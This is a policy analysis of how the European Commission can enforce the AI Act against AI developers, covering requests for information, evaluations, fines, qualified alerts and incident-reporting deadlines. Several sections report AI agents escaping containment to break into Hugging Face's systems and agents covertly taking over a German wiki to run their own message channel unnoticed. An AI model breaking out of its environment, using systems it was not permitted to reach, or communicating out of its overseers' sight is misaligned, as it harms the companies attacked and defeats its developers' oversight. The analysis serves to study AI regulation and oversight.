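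Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission formally request the documents a developer must keep, and anything else it needs to assess whether the developer complies with the Act. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a period for the reply and mention the fines for wrong or misleading answers. The Act doesn't specify how long that period should be.

The request has to concern compliance, so the Office can't simply ask how fast a company's models are improving. This is a small obstacle in practice, because the developer must test its model by state-of-the-art methods. The Office can therefore ask whether the model's score was still rising when the testers stopped, and why they stopped there.

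### Evaluations, measures and fines

The table covers the four formal steps. Most of the procedural detail comes from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The regulation took effect on 10 August, eight days after the powers did, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

| Step | When the Commission can use it | Whom it must consult | Time limit | What the developer can do |
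|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | It needs the information to assess compliance | Nobody | The Commission sets one each time | Answer through lawyers, ask for more time |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | The information was insufficient, or it wants to investigate a systemic risk | The AI Board | The Commission sets one for giving access | Object to the chosen experts, ask for more time |
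| Measures (Article 93) | "Where necessary and appropriate", with an extra condition for risk reduction | Nobody | None | Offer commitments |
| Fine (Article 101) | The developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently | Nobody | At least 21 days for the developer to answer the preliminary findings | See the file, reply in writing, go to court |

The second ground for an evaluation under Article 92 of the AI Act matters most for warnings, because it lets the Office investigate a systemic risk without first showing that a request for information failed. The Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but doesn't need the Board's agreement. Consultation could still be awkward if the Office wanted to evaluate a model from Mistral, a French company, because France would be among the governments it consulted.

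The rules give the Commission more access than outside testers have had so far. It can ask for the model's weights, its source code and everything the developer's own employees can use. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record the tests, which addresses much of the worry that private test questions will end up in training data. The Office may not have enough people to use all this access, but offering a restricted version of the model no longer counts as cooperation.

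The Commission can pick members of the Scientific Panel as outside testers without a separate call. When it judges an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts don't automatically disqualify an expert, but they could count against firms such as Apollo and Irregular that also test for developers. The developer may object to an expert in writing, but the rules don't require the Commission to pause the evaluation while it considers the objection.

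Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model wherever that is "necessary and appropriate", with no mention of an evaluation. Taken literally, this wording means the Commission needs more groundwork to ask for a better filter than to take the model off the market. A court would presumably want good evidence for the harsher step, so the Commission would probably evaluate the model first in either case.

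The Commission's mildest measure, asking a developer to comply with its duties, also has a gap. It covers Articles 53 and 54, on documentation and appointing a representative in the EU, but omits Article 55, which contains the duties to test the model and reduce its risks. If a developer's testing is poor, the Commission may therefore have to negotiate, evaluate the model itself or start proceedings for a fine.

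Negotiation may be the quickest way to a binding result. If the developer offers to reduce a risk, for instance by limiting who can use the model for hacking tasks, the Commission can issue a decision that makes the promise binding and closes the matter. A company that has written its own terms is also unlikely to challenge them in court.

Article 93 provides only for "requests", but the European Commission can fine a company under Article 101 for ignoring one. The fine could be up to €600 million for a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the limit is €15 million.

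Before the Commission fines a developer, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of no more than 50 pages plus evidence. The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the full, unredacted file. If the Office's case against OpenAI relied on a comparison with Google's Model Report, OpenAI's outside lawyers could probably read that report, which might make officials reluctant to use their best evidence. If the Commission imposes a fine, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

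The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts the period, up to a maximum of ten years, not counting time in court. These periods are reasonable for punishing a company, but by the time they end, the model in question would be many generations old.

### Emergency measures

The implementing regulation also lets the Commission act faster by ordering interim measures before it opens proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. The rules set no waiting period and require no hearing for this, though a developer would probably argue in court that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights entitles it to a hearing.

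Before using the emergency power, the Commission must find, on first impression (prima facie), that the developer has broken the Act. That finding would be fairly easy to make against a company that released a dangerous model without testing it. It would be much harder for the 55% model, because that developer's report was complete, punctual and honest. The Office would have to argue that the developer was wrong to judge the risk acceptable, and that the error was bad enough to count as an infringement. An alarming model from a careful developer would therefore normally go through an evaluation instead.

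### Qualified alerts

The European Commission's *Article 90* allows the Scientific Panel to send the Office a formal warning, called a qualified alert, when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. An alert on the second ground can lead the Commission to designate the model as one with systemic risk, which brings heavier duties, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

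Panel members can start drafting an alert at any time. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), more than half of the members, at least 31 of the 60, must support it. If the two biosecurity specialists on the panel were worried about a model, they would have to persuade at least 29 colleagues, most of whom work on other subjects. The panel's rules may allow voting by silence, where members who don't object count as agreeing, which would help a panel of busy professors.

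Once the Office has a complete alert, it has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers or close the alert. This is one of the few firm deadlines in the procedure, but the Office can suspend it by asking for more information, or meet it by closing the alert. The Office must inform the AI Board before it launches any measure. If it goes ahead, a lead author and two contributors from the panel advise the Commission.

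The panel's bigger problem is getting information, because the rules give its members no general access to Model Reports. If a member leading a task wants the Commission to request documents from a developer, a third of the panel must agree, and the Office may take two weeks and then refuse. So the panel is more likely to base an alert on a public system card or on tests of an open-weight model such as Kimi K3. It probably won't notice a jump that appears only in a confidential report.

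No qualified alert is publicly known. The European Commission's page on the panel, updated on 5 November, describes the special meeting on recent incidents but mentions no alert. The panel must normally publish its opinions and recommendations, but it is unclear whether this requirement covers alerts, so the panel may have issued one privately. Even if it issued none after the summer's incidents, that wouldn't be very revealing, because the Office already knew about them.

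### The first formal requests

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, 22 days after its powers took effect. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, writes that the requests were titled "Simple request for information" but were less simple than the title suggests. Mätzler adds that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

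Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, based on an interview with Virkkunen that week, separates the questions about copyright from those about safety. More than 30 companies received the copyright questions, because they hadn't published the required summary of their training data or hadn't answered informal enquiries. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* says that requests went to over 30 companies, which could be read as meaning that all of them had to explain their safety work.

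The safety questions went to some developers of the "most advanced" models, but Virkkunen wouldn't name them or say how many there were. She said others got none because the Office had already been in close contact with them. The number was probably small, since the chapter's drafters expected at most 5 to 15 developers to have these duties.

Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what developers do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The question about evaluators' access is a good one, given that Apollo had three days with Astra. But none of the questions she described is about how fast the models are improving.

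The reply period isn't public. Euractiv explains that if a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too. Similarly, under EU competition law, the Commission can't fine a company for ignoring a "simple request" until it repeats the demand in a formal decision. The wording of Article 101 of the AI Act seems to allow a fine after the first request, so the Commission may be sending the second by choice, which would delay enforcement in an urgent case.

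On 11 September, Regnier told reporters that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, noted that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about the summer's incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarized the story, said that the Office had found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. The requests may be the August ones, since the topics Virkkunen listed in Dublin (security, external evaluation and monitoring) closely match those she had given Euractiv. In late November,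 Uuk reported that the Commission was questioning the two companies about their incidents. By early December, more than three months after the first requests, the Commission had announced no evaluation, measure or fine.

### Who knew about the Hugging Face break-in, and when

The July break-in by OpenAI's models shows how information reached the Office in a real case. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), a machine-written summary, dates the break-in to 11–13 July and reports that OpenAI didn't notice it for days.

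On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems. The company said it had gone to the police, but it didn't know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

It is less clear when the AI Office found out. In August, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reported a complaint from Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, that the EU had learned of the case from "a company blog post". He called on the Office to use its powers more actively. But on 31 July a Commission official had said that both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents before these became public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*.

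Both accounts could be sincere. OpenAI may have told the Office in confidence, leaving members of the Parliament with only the blog post. "Before these became public" could also mean before 16 July or before 21 July. If OpenAI recognised its own models only after Hugging Face's announcement, the Office knew at most five days before everybody else. The Commission could settle this by publishing the date when OpenAI told the Office, which would reveal nothing about how the models got out.

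OpenAI was the first company to slow down, and it did so voluntarily. It stopped developing and testing its advanced models, including Astra, for two weeks, according to another machine-written summary, OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026). The Commission couldn't have ordered the pause in July because its powers hadn't started. It sent its first formal requests 34 days after OpenAI's announcement, and OpenAI released Astra ten days after those requests.

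### Does the Act cover a model that isn't on sale?

The AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing and development of models that aren't yet on the market. This exemption doesn't cover real-world testing, but MLex (2026) explains that it is unclear whether it still applies when a model escapes from a closed test and attacks real systems. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the summer's incidents at all.

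OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible was an internal research model it never released, according to The Next Web. On that basis, *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, by Küsters for the German think tank cep, concludes that the case probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules.

However, a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part. DIGITAL SME, an association of small technology companies, points out in *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* that this model was already on sale in Europe, so OpenAI had a duty to report serious incidents involving it. Herbosch (2026), who sits on the Scientific Panel, also argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable, but that future ones may not be.

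This seems the better reading of the July case, but it makes the duty to report depend on which models OpenAI happened to run together. If OpenAI had run the unreleased model alone, the damage could have been the same and the duty much weaker. The real-world exclusion might still support a duty to report, since a test that ends up inside another company's live systems, even unintentionally, looks a lot like real-world testing.

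The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) may go further than the Act, because signatories promise to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes development. That promise covers OpenAI, but a company that left the Code could fall back on the exemption. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the Parliament, asked the Commission in September to explain how it reads the exemption. The Commission could answer in a page or two of guidance. Only a court can settle the matter, but guidance would at least tell companies which incidents the Office expects them to report.

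### Two, five, ten or fifteen days

The Code sets different deadlines for the first report on an incident, depending on the harm.

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft or escape of a model's weights | 5 days |
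| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

A developer has twice as long to report a death as a security breach, probably because an attack may still be going on and other companies may need to protect themselves, while it can take time to work out whether a model contributed to a death. Until an incident is resolved, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks. It must then send a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

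Each deadline runs from the day the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. In the Hugging Face case, a developer that first suspected its own model on 16 July would have had until 21 July, the day of OpenAI's announcement. If OpenAI knew earlier, its deadline was earlier too. A developer that monitors its models badly gets a later deadline because it finds out later.

The takeover of the German wiki by OpenAI's agents shows how much time that can be. The Next Web reported that the agents used the site for two months and wrote roughly 18,000 posts, and that outside researchers found them. OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks before the company said anything publicly. Nobody has shown that the agents stole or damaged anything, so it isn't clear that any of the four deadlines applied. Still, the Office would want to know early about agents that set up their own message channel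 without anyone at the company noticing.

The Office may also hear about an incident without getting a report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* describes a security incident, known as "RubyGems", that OpenAI did not formally report. A Commission spokesperson said the Office knew of the case and was in contact with the company. The Act doesn't make clear how serious an incident must be before a developer has to report it. If companies could file a short notice for near misses, without admitting fault, they wouldn't have to make that judgment, and officials would have a record of notices to count.

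### From report to binding measure

The table shows how quickly the Commission could act on a Model Report if everything went well. It compares two paths, both starting on the day the Office receives the full report. On the fast path, the Office skips the formal request for information and goes straight to an evaluation of systemic risk. On the other, it takes every step in turn.

| Step | Fast path | Every step in turn | Basis for the figure |
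|---|---|---|---|
| Read the report closely | 7 days | 7 days | Assumed |
| Question the developer informally | 7 days | 14 days | Assumed |
| Send a formal request and wait for the reply | Skipped | 28 days | Assumed; the law sets no period |
| Consult the AI Board | At the same time as the questions | 14 days | Step required by law, length assumed |
| Demand access and get it | 7 days | 14 days | Time limit required by law, length assumed |
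| Test the model and write up the results | 28 days | 28 days | Assumed, from the Code's guideline of 20 business days for developers |
| Discuss a measure with the developer and adopt it | 7 days | 21 days | Assumed |
| Total | 56 days | 126 days | |

Almost every duration is an assumption, because the law fixes few of them. The rules set two firm periods. The Office has two weeks to handle a qualified alert, and a developer has at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings. Neither path includes these periods. An alert could add two weeks or more at the start if the Office waited for it. If the developer ignored the measure, a fine would come later and would add the 21 days and probably many months of legal work.

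The fast path is shorter than most of the intervals between recent releases, but taking every step in turn would take longer than any of them. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, between two and three months later. DW described GPT-5.6 Sol as "recently launched" at the time of OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, and Astra followed on 3 September, at least 44 days after Sol's release. Claude Opus 4.6 came two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

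In this example, the invented model is released on 1 September 2026 and its successor 75 days later, on 15 November. If the developer delivers the full report on the day of the first release, the fast path ends on 27 October, nearly three weeks before the successor's release. If the developer uses the whole grace period and delivers the report on 22 September, the fast path ends on 17 November, two days after the successor's release. If the Commission instead took every step in turn, it would finish on 5 January 2027 with a report delivered on release day, or on 26 January with one delivered at the end of the grace period.

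A late measure can be useful because customers may still be using the old model, and what the Office learned from testing it will help with the next one. But a measure written for one model may not cover its successor, and if the successor is more capable, the Office would have to start again with the more dangerous model.

The fast path is also optimistic, because it assumes that the specialists are free, the Board answers within a week and the developer doesn't argue about access. The summer's events suggest a slower pace, although August is a holiday month in Brussels and the powers were new. Axel Voss's complaint that the two enforcement units need at least 200 people matters more here than it did for reading reports, because the fast path needs testers, lawyers and managers to drop their other work at the same time. If two developers caused alarm in the same month, the Office would probably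 have to delay one of the cases.

The Commission could save time by preparing before it has a particular model in mind. The rules let it keep a standing list of experts, so it needn't search for testers in an emergency. It could draft a standard access decision and agree with the Board on how to hold an urgent consultation within two or three days. It could also give developers a reason to send a draft report a month before release, which the Code permits. If the Office had read the draft, asked its questions and consulted the Board before 1 September, the fast path would end on 13 October.
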